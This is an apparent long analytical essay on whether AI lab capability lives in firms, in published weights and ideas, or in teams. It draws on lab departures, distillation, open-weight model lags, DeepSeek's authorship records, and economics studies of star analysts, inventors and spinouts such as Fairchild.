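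Google's next models did very well in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 30 September Google released its first model above the smaller Flash class in more than seven months, and Artificial Analysis scored it level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later a successor took first place on Artificial Analysis' general index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November Google had released a fourth model in seven weeks, which ranked third behind the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

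The long gap before September began while Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals were probably all still at Google, so their leaving can't have caused it. But the recovery came only three months after Shazeer's announcement and a few weeks after Discovery Loop opened, so much of the work must have been theirs. This shows that Google could finish and release what its former leaders had started. The models Google begins in 2027 will be a fairer test of what the company can do without them.

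### OpenAI after 2021 and 2024

OpenAI's history shows the effects of losing researchers over a longer period. Around the start of 2021 it lost Dario Amodei, its head of research, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, in a group that went on to found Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, more than a year and a half after the group left, and it was the strongest public model when it was released. OpenAI said that it had rebuilt its entire training software over the previous two years, so it was not relying only on what the group had built.

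In 2024 OpenAI lost many of the people who had led its earlier work. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, resigned in May, and John Schulman, another co-founder, left for Anthropic in August. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two research leaders announced their departures on the same day in September. Alec Radford, whose work began the GPT series, left in December. Investors still put $6.6 billion into the company about a week after Murati's announcement.

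OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, two weeks before Murati announced her departure, so the people who left share the credit for it. They deserve much less credit for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and probably very little for the GPT-6 models of 2026, which are among the best in the world. OpenAI has stayed at the frontier even though, if its staff has kept growing 1.7-fold a year, roughly two thirds of its present employees joined after the 2024 departures.

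The firm view's best case is that OpenAI stayed at the frontier after researchers left. But it retained many strong researchers each time, and it had the money and reputation to hire more. This supports the claim that a rich, well-equipped lab can replace a team, but it doesn't show that the firm's routines kept it at the frontier. OpenAI was also clearly ahead in early 2023 and now shares the lead with Anthropic and Google. The departures may have contributed, or competitors may have caught up for other reasons.

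### Do inventors matter more than firms?

The largest body of evidence against the firm view comes from patents. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Cabral, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues, 2020) studied 37 years of US patents by more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies. It estimated that inventors' human capital was five to ten times more important than firm capabilities in explaining the variance in inventors' output.

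In its simplest form, a calculation like this treats an inventor's output as the sum of a fixed personal part, a fixed part for the employer and some noise. Researchers can separate the two fixed parts by following inventors who change firms. If someone's patenting barely changes after a move, the estimate assigns most of it to the person. The researchers then estimate how much of the variation in output across inventors comes from each part.

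That spread doesn't measure importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inventors contribute either 0 or 10 units of output, firms contribute either 50 or 52, and every pairing is equally common. The variance from inventors is 25 and the variance from firms is 1, so inventors explain 25 times as much of the variation. Yet total output is always between 50 and 62 units, and the firm supplies at least 50 of them. Firms explain little of the variation because the two firms are nearly alike. Listed companies with patents all have laboratories, salaries and lawyers, whereas a new AI lab and Google differ enormously in compute.

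The answer also depends on whether one measures the output of individuals or of firms. If each firm in the example has 400 randomly chosen researchers, individual differences mostly cancel out, and the variance in the average researcher's contribution falls from 25 to 25/400, or 0.0625. The variance from firms is still 1, which is 16 times larger. Real researchers don't sort themselves at random. Cabral and colleagues found that highly talented inventors were drawn to firms that employed other talented inventors but had weak inventive capabilities of their own. Such clustering would keep individual differences from cancelling as fully.

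*Decomposing the Drivers of Innovation Performance* (2026) measured innovation by firms instead of individual inventors, and the ranking of explanatory factors changed. Averaged over four measures, the business unit explained 32.6 percent of the variation, star inventors 11.5 percent, the parent corporation 5.5 percent and the technology area 1.9 percent. A business unit is a division within a company, with its own managers, budget and staff. It is smaller than what most people mean by a firm and much larger than a research team, so the result could support either the view that capability lives in firms or the view that it lives in teams.

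Large firms may even get less out of the same people. In employment records for more than 760,000 US inventors, *Where Have All the Creative Talents Gone?* found that inventors hired by established firms earned 12.6 percent more than those hired by young ones, and their innovative output fell by 6 to 11 percent. An inventor who needs little equipment might well do better at a small company, but the balance is likely to be different for one who needs 50,000 chips, as few of the inventors in those records did.

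## The view that capability lives in weights, code and published ideas

A firm can replace researchers who leave partly because they have already written down much of what they knew. People who think capability lives in weights, code and published ideas go further, arguing that nearly everything that matters about building a frontier model is published or leaks within months, so a competent newcomer with enough chips can catch up without hiring anyone from the lab that got there first.

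Supporters of this view can point to cases where the leader disclosed little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a small group of academics who came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. It also cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Within months, several labs had reasoning models of their own, some trained with several times less compute. Part of what spread was the news that these results were possible. A lab that knows a rival has succeeded will pay for a search it might otherwise have thought too risky.

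### How the know-how gets out

Any lab can read about an idea in a published paper and try it. In 2024, DeepSeek described a way to compress the cache, where a model stores information about text it has already read, and reported that its new model's cache took up 93 percent less memory than its old one's. Published code, including DeepSeek's, fills in details that papers leave out.

Weights save more money than code or published ideas, because whoever downloads them can skip the expensive pretraining run. DeepSeek took a partly trained copy of its own general model, trained it on another six trillion tokens, and got a model that it rated comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at coding. Outsiders can continue training published weights in much the same way.

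Distillation lets a lab learn from a model whose weights it has never seen. The lab writes a large set of prompts, such as coding tasks, and sends them to a rival's model as an ordinary customer would. It collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest. Someone who has the rival model's weights can also copy the probability that model gave to each possible next token, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains, but the text alone is enough. The technique is also a published idea. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the name to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, all then at Google.

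Researchers who change jobs bring know-how that was never written down. This only partly fits the artifact view, since the knowledge stays in people's heads, but it does mean that know-how can spread without a whole team moving. Researchers move in both directions, though, and the leading labs pay more. Epoch AI puts early-career research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Hiring probably helps the leaders at least as much as the labs chasing them.

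### How much distillation adds

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By Anthropic's figures, as relayed in *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

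Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, or nearly 8,000 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long, it got a little over one billion. Researchers have needed about four billion to distill DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, into other models, so Claude's answers can't have been a large part of what DeepSeek learned. DeepSeek may have had other sources. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs.

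Distillation helps, but its gains are limited. A student model with 32 billion active parameters, trained on R1's answers, scored 62 percent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 72 percent for R1. A student with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent. Epoch AI loosely estimates that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs several-fold, which is less than the roughly tenfold advantage of the richest labs. A lab that wants its model to reason well across many kinds of task must still run large-scale reinforcement learning itself. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further, arguing that the effect is oversold and that distillation is a good way to start a model reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

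Cutting off access to American models might not end distillation either. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* points out that open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers. Nobody can withdraw those models once they are released.

### A published method and the machines to run it

Weather forecasting is an older example of a published idea that few could use. In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann published the first forecasts made by computer. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) follows the method through several countries.

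A group in Tokyo began to test and extend the method that same year. Japan's weather agency could not afford a computer until 1959, and it was issuing computed forecasts by the end of that year. The lack of a machine had been the obstacle, as the artifact view would predict. But one of the Tokyo researchers had spent two years with Charney's institute in Princeton. Sweden produced the first real-time forecasts in 1954, with a home-built computer modelled on von Neumann's. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had helped set up the Princeton group before returning to Stockholm, led the Swedish programme, and many of his former colleagues came to visit. The forecasters got further from published work alone than Harry Collins's laser builders did, perhaps because print conveys equations better than it conveys the position of a capacitor.

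### How far open-weight models trail

If public material carries most of the capability, labs that depend heavily on it should stay close to the leaders. The usual test is to compare open-weight models with the leaders' models, since most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs with far smaller budgets than the leaders.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index that keeps one scale over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Part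 of any such figure is the time since the last open release.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an Epoch AI index of cyber ability and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored about the same as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, that summer. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older.

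| Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Same index, models since January | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. Labs can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. Release schedules also make the gap look smaller. American labs often test a finished model for months before selling it, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* observes that Chinese labs use that time to keep improving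 theirs. The gap between open models and what OpenAI and Anthropic have in-house must be wider than any figure in the table.

Even so, a few months is a short lag for labs with perhaps a tenth of the compute. The question is whether they kept up this closely by reading published research or by becoming good at the work themselves.

### DeepSeek as the test

DeepSeek began in 2023. In January 2024 it presented a model that it rated above GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, then more than a year old. A year later it released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. Raschka put R1 130 days behind, a gap that starts in the week OpenAI released its preview of o1.

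Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, to trace the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for a single year.

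The list of American institutions, which is more informative than the totals, consists mostly of universities. Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear at all. As far as the records show, DeepSeek came close to the frontier without hiring from the labs it was trying to catch up with.

The list also includes drug companies, hospitals and a charity for infants, so OpenAlex has probably confused some authors with namesakes, which would make the staff appear to have worked at more places than they had. It can also miss past employers, because it would have no record of someone's time at a secretive lab if they published nothing there.

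In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart extended the count to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, a slightly smaller share than before. The number with any American affiliation had risen to 80.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that a newcomer must hire people from an established frontier team, but they don't show that artifacts are enough. Zegart and Johnston found that DeepSeek's authors were more experienced than press accounts suggested. Their median citation count was lower than that of the authors OpenAI listed for o1 (249 against 338), but their median h-index, which rewards a steady run of cited papers, was slightly higher. They also had substantial computing equipment. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of R1's base model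 cost about $6 million, but outside experts thought the company's computing had really cost closer to half a billion dollars.

DeepSeek also seems to have been building a team of its own. Thirty-one people were listed on all five early papers. All four core contributors to its June 2024 coding model were also core contributors to R1 seven months later. The 2026 update, which covered seven papers, again found 31 people listed on all of them. If the counting rules were the same, none of the original 31 had dropped off the author lists in more than two years. Author lists can credit people who have since left, and writing papers together shows shared experience but not cohesion. Still, if the team view were right, we would expect a stable core of people who build successive models together.

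Most likely, published work let DeepSeek start late, and a team it trained itself then built on that work. If so, this kind of know-how takes a capable group about a year or two to acquire, and it doesn't have to come from the people who had it first.

### Why a steady lag settles little

Defenders of the team view will reply that copying a model doesn't teach anyone to make the next one. That is true of someone who only runs the copy. A lab with its own researchers can also train the weights further or use the model's outputs to train another model, though it still has to invent whatever comes after.

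The lag alone doesn't show whether a follower is copying the leaders or advancing independently. On Epoch AI's general index, open models are about eight points, or four months, behind, so the leaders gain roughly two points a month. Suppose one follower only copies, reproducing each advance four months late, while another copies nothing and improves by two points a month, but started four months after the leaders. Both will trail by eight points for as long as the leaders keep improving at that rate. If the leaders stopped, both followers would draw level after four months, but only the second would keep improving and pass them.

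Nobody has run that experiment, but Anthropic's complaint allows a rough substitute. If copying Claude had been the main source of Moonshot's progress, and Anthropic had stopped it in February, Moonshot should have fallen further behind. Its lag at release instead shrank from 95 days for Kimi K3 in the summer to 64 for K3.1 Pro in November. But the copying may have continued. According to the blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, the director of the White House science office accused Moonshot, without publishing proof, of distilling K3 from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot replied that only 37 days separated the two releases. That is too short for a new pretraining run, but perhaps long enough for a last round of training on Claude's answers.

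The followers' own inventions are better evidence of independent ability. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with original methods that show good research judgment, including its compressed cache and a more efficient form of reinforcement learning. The leaders can read about these methods as easily as DeepSeek can read about theirs.

Epoch AI's weak guess is that the gap in capability has held steady because the gap in compute has. On that account, the followers already know enough, and a shortage of chips keeps them a few months behind. Amazon doesn't fit this explanation well. It has the largest spending plans of any technology company and can read the same papers as everyone else. Even with cloud customers to serve, it could surely spare as many chips as a Chinese startup can get. Yet its best open-weight model, Ergo, came out on 1 December, 175 days behind the closed frontier and about three months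 behind Moonshot's.

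## What happens to output when stars and teams move or break up

Amazon's lag suggests that a lab needs experienced people or a well-run organisation as well as papers and money, but one company's ranking isn't enough to tell which. Economists have studied this question in other fields by following people's output after they change employers, lose a collaborator or work for a firm that fails. Most of their subjects are stock analysts, scientists and inventors, whose individual work is easier to count than an AI researcher's.

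### Analysts who changed banks

An analyst at an investment bank studies the companies in one industry and advises investors on their shares. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks fund managers which analysts have helped them most and publishes the top four in each industry. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American banks from 1988 to 1996, counting anyone who appeared in these rankings during those years as a star.

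Analysts make a good test because little else changes when they switch banks. Most live near New York, and they usually keep the same industry and clients. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85 percent thought that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank. If they were right, analysts should have performed just as well after moving.

In the year after a move, 46 percent of the analysts did poorly, and the average loss in performance was about 20 percent. Five years later, average performance still had not returned to its old level. The loss depended heavily on whether the analyst moved between one of the six largest banks and one of the other 72.

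| New employer | Share of moves | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker bank | about 25% | Largest fall, lasting at least five years |
| Comparable bank | 57% | Fell for two years, then recovered |
| Stronger bank | 18% | No significant fall |

Analysts who moved between comparable banks lost the firm-specific part of their output, *f* in the earlier sum, and apparently rebuilt it within two years. Those who moved to a weaker bank could not rebuild the part that depended on resources the new bank lacked. One of them, who had left Merrill Lynch, spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in under an hour. Analysts who moved to a stronger bank did no better than before, so the extra resources seem only to have made up for what they lost by moving.

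Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that the decline in performance was worst among analysts who moved alone or to weaker firms. Those who brought team members with them showed no significant decline, either at first or later. This is some of the closest evidence that a team keeps its ability when it changes employer. But the groups could include salespeople and traders as well as researchers. Salespeople persuade clients to read an analyst's reports, so an analyst who brings them has brought part of the old bank, and the result mixes *f* with *t*.

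These analysts did not move at random. A bank is most likely to poach someone after an unusually good year, and the next year would probably have been worse anyway. Comparing movers with stars who stayed removes only some of this problem. Clients also vote on the rankings, and they judge responsiveness and service as well as the quality of the research, so part of the fall may be a loss of visibility. The new employer may also have promised unusual support to an analyst who can bring a whole team.

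Bringing colleagues did not always work. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in February 1990, the head of its equity business, Arthur Kirsch, took 70 professionals he had picked to County NatWest Securities, the American arm of a British bank. Most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild their business, and Kirsch resigned in December 1992. However, a group that one manager picks from a failing firm is not necessarily a team.

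How well analysts performed after a move also depended on which bank they left. According to Anand's 2012 review of Groysberg's book *Chasing Stars*, performance fell most among analysts who left Merrill Lynch or Goldman Sachs and least among those who left Credit Suisse First Boston or Salomon Brothers. Merrill and Goldman had invested heavily in training and in ways of working that were useful only inside the bank. Women, who made up 18 percent of the sample, showed no significant decline. Groysberg's explanation is that male colleagues often shut them out of informal networks inside the bank, so they built relationships with clients and companies outside it, and those relationships survived a move.

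### Starting something new

A star can join a firm to strengthen an existing business or start a new one. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* (Groysberg and Lee, 2009) compared the two cases among the same kind of analyst. Stars who strengthened an existing business performed worse only in the short term, while those who started a new one performed worse in both the short and the long term. Stars who started a new business could preserve some, but not all, of their performance by bringing a group of colleagues.

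The founders of a new AI lab are closer to the second case, where colleagues help most and the losses are greatest. The comparison is limited because analysts almost never start firms. IESE, a Spanish business school, describes a study of analyst turnover in which only 45 of 1,718 moves were into entrepreneurship and most of the others were to existing employers.

Evidence conflicts on how hiring a star affects a firm's existing staff. IESE's summary of another study reports that hiring star analysts made the analysts already at the firm perform worse, because the newcomers took more in resources than they gave in know-how. But Do and Zhang (2022), in *Peer effects among financial analysts*, found that existing analysts improved when a star arrived. They used data from 1994 to 2017 and judged analysts partly by how accurately they forecast company earnings, which is a better measure of skill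 than a client's vote. They found much weaker evidence that a star's departure hurt the remaining colleagues.

Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria calculated that a bank's shares lost an average of 0.74 percent of their value, or about $24 million, when it announced that it had hired a star. The drop may reflect what banks paid for stars more than what the stars could do.

### Stars who died

People can choose when to change jobs but not when a collaborator dies suddenly. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, identified by funding, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 112 died suddenly while still active, at 67 or younger. The researchers traced 5,267 medical school faculty members who had published with the 112, and matched nearly all of these co-authors with similar scientists whose elite co-author had lived.

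After a star's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8 percent and did not recover. Output here means the number of papers, weighted by how often their journals are cited. Output excluding papers written with the star fell by about 5 percent, so the survivors were also producing less on their own or with others. The loss took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the star's last ideas took that long to run out.

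Close and recent collaborators lost slightly more output than occasional ones, but the difference was statistically insignificant. It should have been much larger if the star had mattered mainly as a member of a working team. Collaborators at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere, and collaborators of stars with influence over research grants did no worse than those of other stars. Co-authors whose research topics were closest to the star's lost more than the rest. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that collaborators had mainly lost a source of ideas.

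This fits better with the view that individuals carry capability than with the view that teams do. But the median co-author had written only one paper with the star, and their last joint paper was eight years old. Most co-authors had their own laboratories and were not members of the star's team in any ordinary sense.

A later study of 452 deaths, which two of the same researchers worked on, found that a field can gain when a star dies. According to Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by newcomers to the field rose by 8.6 percent. A lab that loses a famous researcher might likewise become more willing to try ideas the researcher had dismissed, though the study did not cover changes within organisations.

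### Scientists whom the Nazis dismissed

In 1933 Germany's Nazi government passed a law removing Jewish people and political opponents from public jobs, including university posts. According to Onozuka (2012), a Japanese-language review of the economist Fabian Waldinger's research on the dismissals, German universities lost between 13 and 18 percent of their researchers in 1933 and 1934. Some departments lost more than half and others lost nobody. Most colleagues had not known who had a Jewish grandparent, so the pattern of dismissals had little to do with how well people worked together.

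Waldinger compared departments that lost many scientists with departments that lost few, using data on physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no sign that the scientists who remained in the worst-hit departments published less, even when the people who left were among the best in their field. A drop would be expected if good colleagues in the same department make a scientist more productive.

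An earlier version of the work, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that a strong network of co-authors had a large effect on professors' output, while the quality of their own department had none. Losing one co-author of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. These findings suggest that working on the same problem affects researchers' output, but sharing an employer does not by itself.

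Doctoral students did depend on their department. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science publication database, notes that students in departments that lost professors were less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal and had worse job prospects. Beginners need someone nearby to learn from, whereas senior researchers can keep up with collaborators by letter. An AI lab that lost its senior people might therefore struggle to train new researchers, even while its other experienced researchers stayed productive.

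Scientists in 1930s Germany worked much more independently than AI researchers do now. A chemist could lose half the department and still have a bench, a technician and a problem to work on. An engineer whose code runs on a cluster shared with colleagues depends on them far more, even if they never write a paper together.

### Inventors who lost a partner

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, provide the best evidence that a team has something beyond its members' individual skills. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger between 1996 and 2012. They paired each with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 people who had shared a patent with an inventor who died with 13,350 who had shared one with a matched living inventor.

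Before the death, the inventors who lost a partner had followed a similar path to the comparison group. Eight years later, they earned 4 percent less than that group, about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by later citations, was 15 percent lower. The gap opened gradually, which makes sense if inventions take years to become patents.

The death of a key employee can disrupt a whole company, so co-inventors might suffer from that disruption rather than from losing a partner. Jaravel and colleagues tested this by following 13,828 inventors who had worked for the same employer as an inventor who died but had never patented with that person. They concentrated on firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, where any disruption should be easiest to see. These coworkers' earnings did not fall, and they patented slightly more, perhaps because the death opened up a promotion or freed some of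 the budget.

In partnerships between someone at a university and someone at a company, the survivor lost about as much as other survivors, although the two had never shared an employer while they worked together. Firm-specific capital therefore can't explain the loss.

The loss was larger when the deceased was among the most cited 2 percent, but it was also clear when the two partners earned similar amounts, so stars did not drive the average. There was no detectable loss when the deceased had earned much less than the survivor. Patents without the deceased's name fell by only about 3 percent, compared with 9 percent for all patents, so partners were useful mainly for what the two could invent together.

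### Why the loss grows with time together

Two people might work well together because they happened to suit each other from the start, or because they learned how to over several projects. The difference matters to a company that wants to replace a team. If a good match is mainly luck, a company with many researchers to choose from can find another quickly, but if it comes from experience, the company has to wait while the new team learns to work together.

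Jaravel and colleagues first compared inventors in places with many others in the same specialty with inventors in places with few. Those with more potential partners nearby found new ones sooner but lost just as much, which suggests that a new partner was not an adequate substitute at first.

The researchers then asked whether longer partnerships were harder to replace. They measured the time from a pair's first joint patent to the death, even if the pair had stopped working together, because people who suit each other keep working together for longer and this would have skewed a measure that ended at their last joint patent. Each additional year raised the survivor's annual loss by nearly $1,000. The average annual loss over the whole period was about $3,900, so four more years roughly doubled it.

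Jaravel and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the analysis can't establish cause as firmly as the deaths do, because pairs who first patented together long ago may differ from recent pairs in other ways. Controls for the survivor's age and career made little difference, however. Shared experience also added less when the survivor had met the partner later in life. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that people invest less in a working relationship they expect to be short. If that is right, researchers who expect to change labs every two years will build less team-specific capital than these inventors did.

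Teams also survived changes of employer to some extent. Jaravel and colleagues took teams that had applied for a patent in 2002 and looked at the members' other patents over the surrounding decade. About 30 percent of those patents included at least one other member of the 2002 team. Among patents with a different owner, usually a different employer, the share was still nearly 22 percent.

### Teams whose employer went bankrupt

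A bankruptcy can break up many teams at once while all their members are still alive. Baghai, Silva and Ye (2024), in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, followed American inventors from 1980 to 2015 and compared those whose employer had just filed for bankruptcy with those whose employer would file later. An inventor's output was 3 to 4 percent lower in the ten years after a filing than in the ten years before, and most of the fall came in the first three years. Teams were more likely to split up in the year of the filing and the year after.

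Output fell most for the inventors who relied on teamwork. Baghai and colleagues compared inventors who had shared all their patents with colleagues at the bankrupt firm to inventors who had shared none. The first group's fall in patents was 6 percent larger, and its fall in citations per patent was 10 percent larger. Two years later, its members were also 12 percentage points less likely to be patenting. They had been the more productive group before the bankruptcy, so they are unlikely to have been weaker inventors carried by stronger colleagues.

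Failing research might cause a bankruptcy instead of resulting from it. Baghai and colleagues repeated the analysis with companies that did little research, and again with only the most prolific tenth of inventors. The results held, but they could not rule out every such explanation. The losses are also small compared with those that Jaravel and colleagues found after an inventor's death, probably because people can stay in touch after a bankruptcy.

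Many of them worked together again. Inventors who had worked in teams were more likely to end up at the same new employer as their old teammates, especially if they had produced valuable patents together. Teams also lost less when another industrial company acquired their firm. *Bankruptcy and teams*, an Oxford Law Blogs summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that inventors who rejoined their teammates innovated more than they had before the bankruptcy. It warns that this may be because better teams are more likely to stay together, or because the new employer had more money.

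In states where courts enforce noncompetes, which bar former employees from working for a rival, teams reunited less often and their members' output fell further. This is evidence that moving together protects output, because state law affects whether people can reunite but depends little on how good their team is. But a noncompete can also lower output by keeping an inventor out of a job that suits their individual skills.

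Employers appear to pay more for people who move together. Matt Marx and Bram Timmermans found in Danish employment records that people who changed jobs with a colleague earned more than those who moved alone. But pay depends on bargaining power as well as output, and a group that can refuse an offer together has more bargaining power than one person.

### Whether closeness helps

All of these studies measure shared work, not how much colleagues liked each other or believed in the task. The evidence on shared experience is fairly consistent. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) describes a knee surgeon whose two dedicated teams include nurses who have worked with him for 18 years. He doubts that his faster methods would be practical if his team members kept changing.

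They also studied software projects at Wipro, an Indian technology services company. When team members' experience working together rose by 50 percent, defects fell by 19 percent and deviations from the budget fell by 30 percent. Familiarity predicted results better than the individual experience of members or the project manager did. Managers may have kept successful teams together, which would make familiarity look more useful than it was.

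Cohesion has a smaller and less certain effect. In 1994 Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper combined dozens of studies of groups and found that cohesive ones performed slightly better. Commitment to the task explained the link, while liking one another and taking pride in the group added little. Success also seemed to increase cohesion more than cohesion increased success, so a team that has just built a leading model will probably feel close whether or not closeness helped to build it.

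A 2003 review by Daniel Beal and colleagues re-examined the link between group cohesion and performance, using more careful definitions of performance. It found that liking, pride and commitment to the task were all related to performance, so it disagrees with the earlier review about which kind of closeness matters. Cohesion was more strongly related to how efficiently a group worked than to how much it produced, and its link to performance was stronger where members' tasks depended closely on one another. Training a model involves tasks like these, so cohesion may matter more in AI labs than in the average group.

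In the patent data, Jaravel and colleagues looked at groups of three inventors in which one had previously worked with each of the other two, who had never worked with each other before. When the connecting inventor died, the survivors' losses were roughly 15 to 30 percent larger than when one of the others died. The survivors may have trusted each other mainly through the inventor who died. The leader who recruits everyone in a lift-out may be equally hard to replace.

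### What carries over to AI

The most obvious difference is size, since most of the patents with several inventors in Jaravel and colleagues' data had only two or three. If a team's value lies in relationships between pairs of people, hiring away only part of the team destroys a large share of that value. When 30 people leave a group of 40 together, they keep 435 of its 780 pairs, the ten who remain keep 45, and the other 300 are split up.

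That calculation assumes that every pair matters equally, which is unlikely. If the 40 people instead work in four groups of ten, on data, pretraining, later training and infrastructure, and only relationships within a group matter, there are 180 useful pairs. If three whole groups leave, they take 135 pairs, the other 45 stay behind, and none is lost. The departing team would still need to replace the fourth group, but so would any employer. Whether a lift-out keeps its value may therefore depend less on how many people leave than on whether they leave in complete working groups.

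The second difference is that AI research needs much more capital. An analyst needs a desk, data and a sales force, and a typical inventor needs a modest laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues warned that collaboration might work differently where progress depends on expensive equipment. Even surgeons, who need far less equipment of that kind than AI researchers, did better at the hospital where they operated most.

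What happened to the analysts is a rough guide to how the shortage of equipment might affect researchers. A researcher who leaves Google for a new lab with a fraction of the chips resembles an analyst who leaves one of the six largest banks for a small one, and those analysts' performance fell the most and for the longest. But a new lab can rent chips if investors will pay, whereas an analyst could not rent Merrill Lynch's reputation or contacts. Enough money could make the researcher's move more like one between comparable employers.

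Even a move to a comparable lab might slow frontier researchers. Analysts who moved between comparable banks took two years to recover, at least four times the three to six months that separate leading models from close followers. AI researchers may adapt faster, because programming languages and training methods are much the same everywhere. Those who move as a team should also have less to relearn. Yet a new lab whose team took even one year to regain its old speed would start well behind.

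Losses in individual output are harder to translate into losses for a lab. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a key group slowed a lab's progress by 15 percent, the fall in citation-weighted patents after a co-inventor's death. After a year, the lab would be a little under two months behind where it would otherwise have been. That would be a noticeable loss when a few labs overtake one another every few weeks, but the lab would still be ahead of the best open-weight models. The real slowdown could be far greater if the people who left were the only ones who understood some essential part of the work, or close to zero if ten others were ready to take over.

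## What AI lab spinouts and mass hires have shown

Most of the analysts and inventors in those studies moved to existing firms, but AI researchers who leave a lab often start a competing company, or spinout. A spinout is a harder test of the team view than a move between banks, because the founders leave the old lab's chips, code and data behind. Engineers in other industries were founding spinouts decades ago, and economists know how most of those companies turned out.

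### Fairchild and its descendants

In September 1957 eight scientists and engineers resigned from the Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in California. William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, had hired them over the previous year and a half, and they could no longer stand working for him. Fairchild Camera and Instrument paid for them to start Fairchild Semiconductor. Within two years one of the eight, Jean Hoerni, had invented a way of making flat transistors that suited mass production, and another, Robert Noyce, had used it to design a practical integrated circuit. Shockley's company never had a commercial success.

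The eight who left Shockley's laboratory seem to have carried their ability as a team to a new employer after little more than a year together. But the laboratory was a struggling startup, so they gave up little equipment by leaving, and Fairchild Camera paid to replace it.

Fairchild then lost its own people. Noyce and another of the eight, Gordon Moore, founded Intel in 1968. Fairchild's marketing chief, Jerry Sanders, founded AMD with seven others in 1969, and by the end of that year all eight of Fairchild's founders had left. Fairchild, once the industry's technical leader, declined during the 1970s, and an oil-services company bought it in 1979.

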